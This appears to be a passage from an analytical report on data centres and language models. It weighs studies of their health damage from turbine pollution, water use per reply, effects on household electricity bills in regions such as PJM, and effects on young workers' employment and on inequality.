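Nitrogen oxides turn into fine nitrate particles as they drift. In the modelling, these particles cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. With a newer study of how deadly particles are, the estimate is 8.5 deaths. Both estimates leave out ozone, the particles that the turbines emit directly, and asthma from nitrogen dioxide.

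About 116,000 people, most of them Black, live where the satellites detected the clearest increase. Most of the modelled deaths occur elsewhere because the particles take hours to form. Half occur more than about 150 km away, and 82% occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines.

The fleet's nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much health damage per unit of electricity as the grid's. Including sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the fleet and the grid do about equal damage, because the grid still includes coal plants. A better gas plant would do less damage than either. Fourteen of Southaven's turbines have a catalytic filter that removes most nitrogen oxides. The turbines without one generate 78% of the electricity and emit 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Fitting them with filters would prevent 88% of the deaths.

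Filters would not reduce the fleet's CO2 emissions. The team's emission rates imply that the fleet generates around 590 megawatts on average, or 5.2 TWh a year. At 640 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of small gas turbines, it emits about 3.3 million tonnes a year, which does about $630 million of damage at $190 a tonne. Even at a site notorious for its local pollution, climate damage is probably more than ten times the health damage that the team could value in dollars.

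Health damage may be greater elsewhere than in Southaven. Bove cites a study of a data centre that generates its own power in northern Virginia, a much more densely populated area. The study, commissioned by a regional environmental group, estimates the site's health damage at $53 million to $99 million a year.

### Water per prompt

Many data centres evaporate water on site to cool their servers, and the power plants that supply them evaporate more. Water consumption is the water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its source, while withdrawal is all the water a site takes. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) point out in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* that it is often unclear whether published figures are for consumption or withdrawal.

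The Harvard group that counted hyperscale emissions has also estimated water consumption. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimates that 472 sites, which together use 116 TWh of electricity a year, consume about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly what 2 to 3 million people use at home. Power plants account for three quarters of this water, partly through evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Many researchers would not attribute that evaporation to electricity, since reservoirs also store water for farms and towns. Excluding it lowers the total to about 200 billion litres.

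Dividing water consumption by electricity use gives 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 without the reservoirs. A reply that uses 0.3 Wh therefore consumes about 0.8 millilitres of water, or 0.5 without the reservoirs.

| Estimate | Millilitres per reply | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.26 | Cooling on site |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.3 | Not stated |
| 0.3 Wh at the rate of Guidi and Dominici | 0.5–0.8 | Cooling and power plants |
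| Mistral AI, 400-token reply | 45 | Direct and indirect use |
| GPT-3, 2023 estimate | 10–50 | Cooling and power plants |

The last row is the source of the popular claim that a chatbot conversation uses a bottle of water. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length replies. At 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, each reply would need 4 to 19 Wh. That was conceivable for GPT-3 but is far above the 0.3 Wh of a short reply in 2025.

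Schön and colleagues note that Google's figure excludes the water used by power plants and Mistral's includes it. Counting that water makes the total only about four times on-site use, but Mistral's figure is more than 170 times Google's. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the model, the servers or the local power supply, and Mistral has not disclosed enough to tell which.

At 2.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, 20 prompts a day use about 6 litres a year, the volume of one toilet flush. Running agents at Couch's rate uses about 1,250 litres a year. Producing a kilogram of beef takes around 550 litres of river water and groundwater, on a widely used global average, so a year of this heavy agent use takes as much water as producing a little over 2 kg of beef.

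### Farms, golf courses and national totals

American data centres of all kinds consume 64 to 72 billion litres of water a year on site, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). The US Geological Survey estimates that irrigation consumed about 100 trillion litres in 2015, about 1,500 times as much. Golf courses watered their grass with around 2 trillion litres in 2020, about 30 times what data centres consume on site.

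The power plants that supply data centres use far more water than on-site cooling does, according to the investors' group Ceres (Boudreau, 2026, *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*). The Water Foundation cites an estimate of 800 billion litres for 2023, including power plants, which would bring data centres' water use to nearly 1% of irrigation's. That estimate is equivalent to 4 to 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than twice Guidi and Dominici's rate for power plants, so it is probably near the top of the plausible range.

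Muller's $25 billion estimate leaves out water, but including it would not change the total much. Replacing every litre with desalinated seawater, at perhaps $2 per thousand litres, would cost half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a twentieth of the damage from air pollution and carbon. This national average is not much use to inland towns, however, because they can't buy desalinated seawater.

### When a town runs short

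The harm from a data centre's water use depends on its location, because water, unlike electricity, is rarely moved across several states. A litre may matter a great deal in Arizona and not at all in a rainy valley. A mapping study described by Nield (2026) in *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows* found that around 25% of the world's 9,347 known data centres are in places where demand for water exceeds supply in at least one month of the year, and 523 are in places where it does so for at least nine months. In 41% of locations, data centres compete for water mainly with cities, and in 28% mainly with farms.

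Other counts are higher because they use looser tests. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) finds that nearly 75% of 4,147 American data centres face moderate or extreme water stress for at least one month a year, and 12% face it all year. These counts show that data centres share scarce water, but they don't measure harm, and the mapping team says that nobody yet knows how much other users lose.

Cooling and power generation strain water supplies in different places. Guidi and Dominici find that on-site cooling is most worrying in dry western and south-central river basins, while three grid regions account for 59% of the water that power plants consume. A data centre in Virginia can use little water on site while the distant power plants that supply it draw heavily on nearby rivers.

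A typical large data centre withdraws about 460,000 litres a day, nearly seven times as much as a large office building and more than a hospital, according to Cooley and Shimabuku's figures for 65 sites. The largest of the 65 withdrew almost 15 million litres a day. Industry groups say that most data centres use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study of Virginia. Both claims could be right, since the 65 sites belong mostly to large technology companies, and smaller data centres use much less.

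Farms are the more useful comparison in dry regions. The typical site in the sample consumes about 120 million litres a year, as much as 16 acres of alfalfa in the Arizona desert, where the crop needs around six feet of water a year. The site with the highest consumption uses as much as about 500 acres. A data centre that replaces an irrigated farm of the same size may therefore leave more water in the aquifer. The comparison is less useful for a data centre that connects to a small town's drinking water supply, and municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water in the United States, according to the Water Foundation.

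Water systems have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when data centres evaporate the most and households water their lawns. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a data centre's peak daily demand is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times. A hospital's peak is usually less than three times its average. A data centre's annual water use can therefore look modest even though supplying it requires very large pipes, pumps and treatment plants.

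In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 23 million litres of water a day, which could have used up the county's surplus. In Indiana, a technology company may have to wait until 2031 to run a data centre at full capacity, because the water project it depends on, which will cost more than $1 billion, will take about six years. If sites go on using water at the 2024 rate, American data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 3.8 billion. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, which is a large sum for the water utilities that would have to build it first, though small for the AI industry.

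Operators can avoid evaporating water by cooling with air, and Google says it will do this at new sites in areas with high water stress. But air cooling uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. At one company's planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling will cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% at the summer peak, when the grid is under most strain. With air cooling, some of the water saved would evaporate at power plants instead, and the plants that run at the summer peak are mostly gas turbines.

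## Do data centres raise household electricity bills, and whose?

Up to 2024, data centres had little effect on the average American household's electricity bill. The main studies' estimates range from a $6 decrease to a $6 increase a month, on a typical bill of $165. Since 2025 there has been stronger evidence of increases in some regions, especially in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states. Almost all of this research is American, and it covers data centres of every kind. Nobody has measured the effect of LLMs, or even of AI, separately.

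### Why a big new customer can move prices either way

The price of electricity has to cover fixed costs and energy costs, which are mostly fuel. Grid operators call on the cheapest power plants first, and in most American markets every plant receives the price of the most expensive one running. According to *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, running costs in 2025 ranged from $14 to $558 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh) at gas-fired units and averaged $356 at oil-fired ones. When supply is tight, a small rise in demand can therefore raise the price of every kilowatt-hour.

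The fixed costs of lines, substations and power plants stay the same however much customers use the equipment, so a new customer who contributes to them lowers everyone else's share. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, add that lasting demand leads companies to build new plants, which tend to cost less per kilowatt-hour than existing ones. They show that if nothing delays construction, average prices fall whenever the cost of supplying extra electricity, including the capacity to supply it reliably, is below the current average cost.

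Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year, with fixed costs of $1 billion and energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year, which pushes the energy price up to 5.5 cents.

| Case | Fixed costs, cents per kWh | Energy, cents per kWh | Household price, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| New equipment costs $100 million a year, and everyone pays the same rate | 9.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
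| New equipment costs $300 million a year, and everyone pays the same rate | 10.8 | 5.5 | 16.3 |
| New equipment costs $100 million a year, and the data centre pays only 4 cents towards fixed costs | 10.2 | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| The utility spends $100 million a year on equipment, and the data centre never opens | 11.0 | 5.0 | 16.0 |

If everyone pays the same rate, households gain as long as the new equipment costs less than $140 million a year. They lose if it costs more, if the data centre negotiates a big enough discount, or if the data centre never opens. Watten told Fortune (2026) that data centres could raise prices in a way they have not in the past if the expected demand fails to appear. This is a realistic worry, because dozens of utilities received requests to connect at least 700 GW of data centres in 2025, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *Data Center Resources*.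 The country's average load in 2023 was 477 GW.

### How utilities divide the cost

Most American utilities recover their costs through rate cases. The utility reports its spending to a state commission and asks for rates that cover it plus an allowed profit. The commission then divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. Each class pays the same rates across the utility's whole territory, so people who live next to a data centre pay the same rates as people 50 miles away. Large customers usually have their own rates, which include charges based on their highest demand and are supposed to reflect the cost of serving them.

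Grid costs are often divided according to how much electricity each group of customers used in the past. Suppose a grid company spends $100 million on a line for a data centre that will open in three years. If households used 40% of the electricity last year, they pay 40% of the line's cost, and the data centre pays nothing because it has not used any yet. Its share rises once it opens, but by then the company may be building lines for the next data centre, which existing customers start paying for.

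Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated the size of this effect in a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, using data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres on four large American grids. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a news summary, reports that they found the growth of data centres caused $8.25 billion of grid infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centres paid $3.12 billion (38%), and the other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents, sometimes in other states. For example, people in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades that serve data centres in Virginia.

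If the four grids are those of PJM, Texas, California and New York, they serve about 55 million households, and $5.13 billion comes to about $90 each. Grid companies normally recover the cost of a line over decades, so if the $5.13 billion is the cost of building the lines, and not one year's charges, each household would pay something like $10 to $15 a year. EnergySage's *You're paying for AI on your electric bills* reports that Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 cases in which utilities spent $4.3 billion on equipment to connect data centres and passed the cost on to ordinary customers. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says consumers paid the $4.3 billion in a single year, which is probably wrong because utilities would normally recover this spending over decades too.

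The 38% also doesn't show that households are worse off overall, because Feng and You measured who pays for new lines, which is only one part of a bill. In the example where new equipment costs $100 million a year and everyone pays the same rate, the data centre pays only 17% of that $100 million, but household prices still fall because it also pays 17% of the old $1 billion. Neuman (2026) finds in *AI data centers*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, that the benefits to residential customers are hard to determine too.

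Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that the state's current rates "appropriately allocate costs", meaning that each class of customer is charged for the costs it causes, according to the free-market think tank AEI, which quotes them. They also projected that data centres could raise residential bills in future if the rates did not change. Their finding about current rates is compatible with Cornell's, since a state can divide its own costs fairly among its customers while passing some on to neighbouring states. More generally, researchers at Harvard Law School warn in Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) that utilities make special deals with data centres that pass costs on to other customers unless regulators work hard to oppose them.

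### Wholesale prices

Most studies of wholesale markets, where utilities buy power from generators, find that data centres raise prices. Kay and colleagues modelled these markets hour by hour, with and without data centres, across 23 regions that trade with one another. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028. A draft from March put the national effect so far at 2% to 6%, but it did not model trade between regions, which spreads price increases to places with few data centres.

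About half of the extra money generators receive goes to plants that would have run anyway. Utilities that own their plants and sell at regulated rates pass less of the increase on to households.

Feng and You's estimate for Virginia is 15%, the same as the Dallas Fed's. They found increases of nearly 17% around Dallas and almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, but no clear change in New York. The Dallas Fed's March draft found little effect in most of California. Local bottlenecks could explain some of the difference, because a data centre on a crowded line raises prices there and hardly anywhere else. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California (USC) found that congestion costs rose by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh at points on California's grid where data centres connected. That is only about 5% of a typical wholesale price, much less than the Cornell estimate.

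Ryu and Hiatt also studied 55 price zones in Texas, the Midwest, the Plains and PJM between 2020 and 2025. Wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per MWh, about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, in the year after a data centre arrived. Hiatt co-wrote the summary of these results, *Rising Electricity Rates*, for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that blames wind and solar power for higher bills.

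Common Dreams repeats a claim by the advocacy group Public Citizen that residents' electricity costs have risen by over 250% in five years in some areas with many data centres. That can't be true of household bills, since average residential prices have risen by a little over 30% since 2020. The claim probably refers to wholesale prices at particular points on the grid.

### Household prices up to 2024

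The studies disagree even on whether data centres raise or lower the retail rates that households pay. The last column of the table applies each result to a monthly bill of $165, the cost of 900 kWh at the average price in July 2026.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect on household prices | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Watershed | States with more and fewer data centres, 2015–2024 | −3.5% for each doubling of capacity | −6 |
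| Rutgers | Bills in areas with and without data centres, 2014–2024 | None detectable | −2 to +2 |
| USC | Utilities with more and less data centre capacity, 2015–2025 | +0.6% for each doubling of capacity | +1 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Causes of price increases, 2020–2025 | 4% of the total increase | +1.50 |
| MIT | Utilities before and after data centres arrived, 2010–2024 | +2.1% | +3.50 |
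| Georgia Tech | Counties before and after their first data centre | +3.6% | +6 |

The MIT figures come from EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026), and the Harvard and Pennsylvania ones from a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Industrial customers fared worse than households in two of the studies. Data centres accounted for 15% of the rise in industrial prices in the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, and raised industrial prices by 6.6% in the Georgia Tech study. The Georgia Tech figures are for counties with little spillover from their neighbours, and E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) calls for further investigation before they are applied to today's clusters of large data centres. E3, a consultancy, has also done research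 for Amazon.

The most favourable result comes from Watten and colleagues, who work for EPRI, a research institute funded mostly by electric utilities, and Watershed, which sells carbon accounting software. The main problem was that developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear to lower prices in a simple comparison. To avoid this, the team used each state's highway length in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centres would be built. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways and data centres need fast connections, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres. The 1947 plan can't have been a response to today's electricity prices.

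The result depends heavily on using highways to estimate the effect. Comparing each state with itself over time, without the highways, gave an effect a tenth as large, and an analysis of annual price changes found no effect. For a given population, a longer highway network also means a larger, more sparsely populated state, and such states may have cheap electricity for reasons the study doesn't control for.

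The size of the effect also looks overstated. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres cut the average customer's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but they use the effect estimated over the whole period from 2015. Their estimate for 2019–2024 alone is half as large, which gives a cut of under 3%. Their formula also implies that prices fall by about 2.4% when capacity doubles, not 3.5%.

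In *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026), Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University describes a study with colleagues that matched household bills from census surveys with the locations of 2,277 data centres. Bills were $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data centre, but only $0.90 higher when compared with places that had similar bills beforehand. Because utilities set rates across their whole territory, the team also compared territories, and its estimates ranged from $2.00 lower to $0.35 higher. Neither the $0.90 difference nor any of the territory estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

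### Reconciling the two sets of results

Wholesale prices can rise while household bills stay nearly flat, because wholesale energy makes up perhaps a quarter to a third of the retail price. A 6.9% increase in wholesale prices therefore adds about 2% to a household's bill, which is almost exactly the MIT estimate. In northern Virginia, a 15% increase in wholesale prices would add 4% to 5%.

Data centres can also lower household bills by sharing fixed costs. They use about 5% of American electricity. If they paid the same rate as everyone else and needed no new equipment, they would lower everyone's bill by about 3.5%. But they pay lower rates and need a great deal of new equipment, so the true saving is smaller. A 2% increase and a saving of between nothing and 3.5% give a net effect close to zero, as most of the household studies find. Kay and colleagues also consider the effect of data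 centres on fixed costs ambiguous.

The Dallas model holds the supply of power plants fixed, so it leaves out any plants that companies build in response to data centres. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which uses county data for 2010 to 2024, finds a lag of about three years between a county's first data centre and the growth in generating capacity. Prices could rise when a data centre opens and fall some years later. Watten and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the savings they found took years to appear.

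### Since 2025

Most of the studies that find little effect on households stop at the end of 2024, just before electricity prices began to outpace inflation. From 2021 to 2024, average electricity prices rose by 5.2% a year, slightly less than other consumer prices. In 2025, residential prices rose by 7.1%, more than double the rate of inflation, according to Consumer Reports. A literature review by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which had support from Google's charitable arm, also dates this change to 2025. In Virginia, residential prices rose by more than 13% in the year to mid-2026, Fortune reports, compared with 4.9% nationally in the year to July.

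The clearest link between data centres and household bills is in PJM, which holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price for the year from June 2025 was $269.92 per megawatt per day across most of the region, up from $28.92 the year before. A household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $18 a month more if its utility passed on the whole increase. E3 attributes about half of the rise to growth in demand, mostly from data centres, so their part would be about $9. PJM also blamed tighter supply and changes to the auction rules.

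Some households in the region don't pay this. Some states let utilities own power plants as well as power lines, and those utilities can supply their own capacity instead of buying it at auction, according to slides from IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University. Across PJM, securing supply for data centres through 2027 costs $16.6 billion, according to a watchdog report cited by Common Dreams. That is about $255 for each of the region's 65 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

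Across the country, growth in demand has gone with lower prices, but *Caught in the Current* (2026), a study of electricity prices by the American research firm Rhodium Group, finds that proposed data centres have already raised prices in PJM. PJM's auction buys capacity for the demand that PJM forecasts, so data centres there can raise prices while they are still being planned, contrary to NCEA's argument that planned data centres can't be responsible for past price increases.

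*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers completed 371 announced data centre projects, totalling 38.9 GW, by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $18 a month for a home that uses 1,100 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. New gas plants near the data centres would lower the increase to 0.92 cents. If data centres paid none of the transmission costs, the increase would be 1.87 cents.

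These results suggest that making data centres pay for their own power lines would remove less than a third of the increase, while building more power plants would remove almost half. But developers probably won't complete all 371 projects, so $18 a month is a high estimate.

### Gas, storms and old power lines

Data centres could also raise the price of natural gas, which would affect heating bills and everyone's electricity bills. Watten and colleagues estimate that generating power for data centres took about 2% of American gas consumption in 2024. They put this at 0.04% of world consumption, but it should be about 0.4%, because the United States burns about 22% of the world's gas. Either figure supports their view that the effect on gas prices was small that year.

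Their argument is weaker for later years. They reason that American gas trades on a world market, so extra American demand has little influence on the price. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz pushed American gas exports to the limit of the export terminals. When the terminals are full, extra gas can't leave the country, so the domestic price depends much more on domestic demand.

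Berkeley Lab expects American data centres to use about 450 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If gas plants generated half of that, they would burn about 4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or nearly 5% of American consumption. As a rough guide, if each 1% rise in price changed supply and demand by a combined 0.5% to 1%, gas would become 5% to 10% more expensive. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a home that burns 11,500 kWh of it a year would pay about $8 to $16 more a year. A team at the business school HEC Paris finds that building renewables for data centres would reduce exposure to gas prices but have little effect on average electricity prices.

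So far, other causes have raised bills far more than data centres have. In the Harvard and Pennsylvania study, 96% of the increase in residential prices between 2020 and 2025 had other causes, and co-author Serguei Netessine points to gas prices, an ageing grid, wildfires and hurricanes. California's prices rose by about 40% in the years to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added few data centres for its size. Virginia has many data centres, but its increases were close to the national average over the same years.

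Rhodium Group gives a similar list and adds inflation, policy changes and higher spending on local lines. It also explains why gas matters more than it used to. Power companies paid 44% less for gas in 2011–2020 than in the decade before, and gas grew from 25% of generation to over 40%. Cheap gas helped keep bills flat for a decade, but bills now rise more when gas prices rise. The effects of data centres and old equipment on costs are also hard to separate, because a utility that replaces a 50-year-old substation will often build a bigger one if it expects new customers.

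### Which households pay

Lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs in Feng and You's study, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026). Even an equal increase would take a larger share of a low-income household's income. An extra $10 a month is 0.6% of a $20,000 annual income and 0.06% of a $200,000 one. Rural homes also tend to use more electricity, partly because many have no piped gas and rely on electric heating.

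Studies have reached conflicting results on whether data centres raise prices at rural utilities. Many rural Americans buy their power from cooperatives, which their customers own. Ryu and Hiatt found that data centres raised residential prices mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, with no significant effect at investor-owned companies, which serve 68% of customers. They attribute this to small utilities having fewer customers to share the costs and less ability to protect themselves against swings in wholesale prices. The MIT team instead found that prices rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, by less at publicly owned ones and not at all at cooperatives.

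The MIT team also found larger effects in states that have deregulated power generation, where households are more exposed to wholesale prices. This fits what happened in PJM and suggests that a household's electricity market may matter more than whether it is rural or urban. Data centres could add more to the bill of a low-income family in a New Jersey city than to that of a farmer in a state where the utility owns its plants.

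Data centres bring tax revenue to the counties that host them, which can fund schools or lower other local taxes. Households elsewhere can end up helping to pay for the power lines without receiving any of that revenue, as when a household in Ohio helps pay for a line in Virginia.

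## Do language models widen inequality through jobs, wages and ownership?

So far, language models seem to have affected hiring and shareholders' wealth much more than pay. Employment among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen about 19% behind that of others their age, though other causes probably explain part of the gap. Investors in AI companies have gained trillions of dollars, while most studies of pay find little change. The research on jobs and pay covers generative AI, which in most offices means LLMs. The wealth figures cover all kinds of AI, and the tax-break figures cover all data centres.

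### Fewer openings for young workers

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) grouped the occupations in ADP's records by how much of their work an LLM could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a gap that was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no such gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

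AI would explain some features of this pattern well. The losses are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of it predates widespread use of generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

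Government records show a similar fall. In *You're (not) Hired*, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

Young people without a degree may be losing more jobs to AI than graduates, though most commentary is about graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now includes survey data for 2026, examines the quarter of occupations whose exposure to AI rose most. Employment of people under 30 in those occupations fell about 9% in three years, and about 15% among those without a bachelor's degree. In the least exposed quarter, employment rose 2% or 3% for both groups.

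### The Danish registers

Danish data, unlike American payroll data, show which employers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations from software development to teaching. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours to compare how chatbot users and non-users had fared since November 2022.

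The study found almost no difference, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Even daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day had no extra gain.

In Denmark too, early-career workers' share of jobs in these occupations fell, by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut early-career jobs more than others did. The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which make up 43% of the total. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.14 of the 0.6 points.

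This is the best evidence against a large early effect, but it has weaknesses. The records stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. About 40% of workers in the comparison group had also used chatbots, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. And if employers everywhere cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, the two groups of workplaces would look alike. Humlum and Vestergaard consider such spillovers and think they are small.

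By contrast, in the American study *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Guy Lichtinger, an economist who has studied AI adoption by firms with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, reports that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The study infers adoption from job advertisements for workers with AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements reflect ordinary chatbot use.

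### Other explanations for the hiring slump

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work is a cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also finds that the decline in those jobs began before ChatGPT. Another possible cause is the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* suggests that other factors explain the decline around 2022, and that a direct effect of AI is more plausible from 2024.

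Unemployment figures show even less sign of an effect. New graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Since 2022, though, unemployment among all workers has risen slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85), according to SIEPR. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree.

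Young workers in these jobs also do badly in ordinary downturns. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used the same calculation to compare three periods. Young workers' employment in exposed industries, relative to older workers' and to other industries, fell about 16% in the recent period, 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the two earlier periods but have not in the recent one, which suggests a cause that affects beginners in particular, such as AI or remote work.

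Studies that find no effect could also be missing a real one. In *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026), Meng and Chen report that American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, employment would be about 2% lower. The two main survey comparisons they re-estimated are too imprecise to rule out a fall that large.

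Language models probably have not widened inequality through job losses. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work. Only 5% of American firms report any effect on employment, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, and those firms are evenly split between gains and losses.

### Weaker workers gain most in experiments

When researchers give people an LLM and a task, the weakest performers usually improve most. The table uses figures from Lichtinger, SIEPR and *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve.

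| People and task | Weaker or less experienced | Stronger or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 customer-support agents | 30% more problems resolved an hour | Little gain in speed, slightly lower quality |
| Management consultants | Quality up 43% | Quality up 17% |
| Professionals writing short reports | Largest gains | Smaller gains (on average 40% less time, 18% better quality) |
| Adults with and without higher education, one business problem | Three quarters of the gap closed | – |
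| Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser | Lower revenue and profit than without it | Better-tailored advice |

The Kenyan result is the exception. Weaker entrepreneurs tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their business, while stronger ones got more specific suggestions and made better use of them. The gains can also disappear when the AI is taken away. In the experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the gap between the two education groups persisted in a later exercise without AI.

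### Narrower gaps in one job, wider gaps between jobs

Suppose a call centre employs 50 novices, who each resolve two problems an hour, and 50 experienced agents, who each resolve three. With an LLM, the novices resolve 2.6 each and the experienced agents still resolve three. The gap between them falls from 50% to 15%, and the centre can handle 280 problems an hour instead of 250. If customers still bring only 250, the company needs about 89 agents. Pay may become more equal among the 89, but the other 11 lose their wages. If cheaper service attracts more customers, all 100 may keep their jobs.

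Suppose the same LLM lets a lawyer who earns four times as much as a call-centre agent take on 30% more clients. The lawyer's income rises, and the gap between lawyers and agents widens, even though the gap among agents has narrowed.

Lichtinger makes the same point about seniority. A new lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients, so an experiment that gives both a memo to draft misses the firm's decision to hire fewer new lawyers. Experiments also give the tool to people who already have the work, so they can't measure the loss of jobs that employers never create.

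One effect outside the experiments favours equality. If an LLM lowers the skill a job needs, more people can do it, and competition holds down the pay of existing workers. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) builds a model of the American labour market around this effect. In its middle scenario, average wages rise 28% and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls 24%. When the model includes the cost of learning to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio still falls 15%, but average wages rise only 0.3%. With average wages almost unchanged, much of the narrowing must come from lower wages near the top.

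That cost matters because people with more education are much more likely to use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less.

Other models produce different results because they rest on different assumptions about which workers AI replaces. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose skills go into producing AI gain most, while the wages of those whom AI can fully replace are tied to its falling price. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that inequality can fall at first and then rise as a technology improves. A tool that outperforms only the weakest workers brings them closer to the rest, while a better one can leave high pay to the few people who still outperform it. If that is right, experiments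 with 2023 chatbots are a poor guide to how 2026 agents affect inequality.

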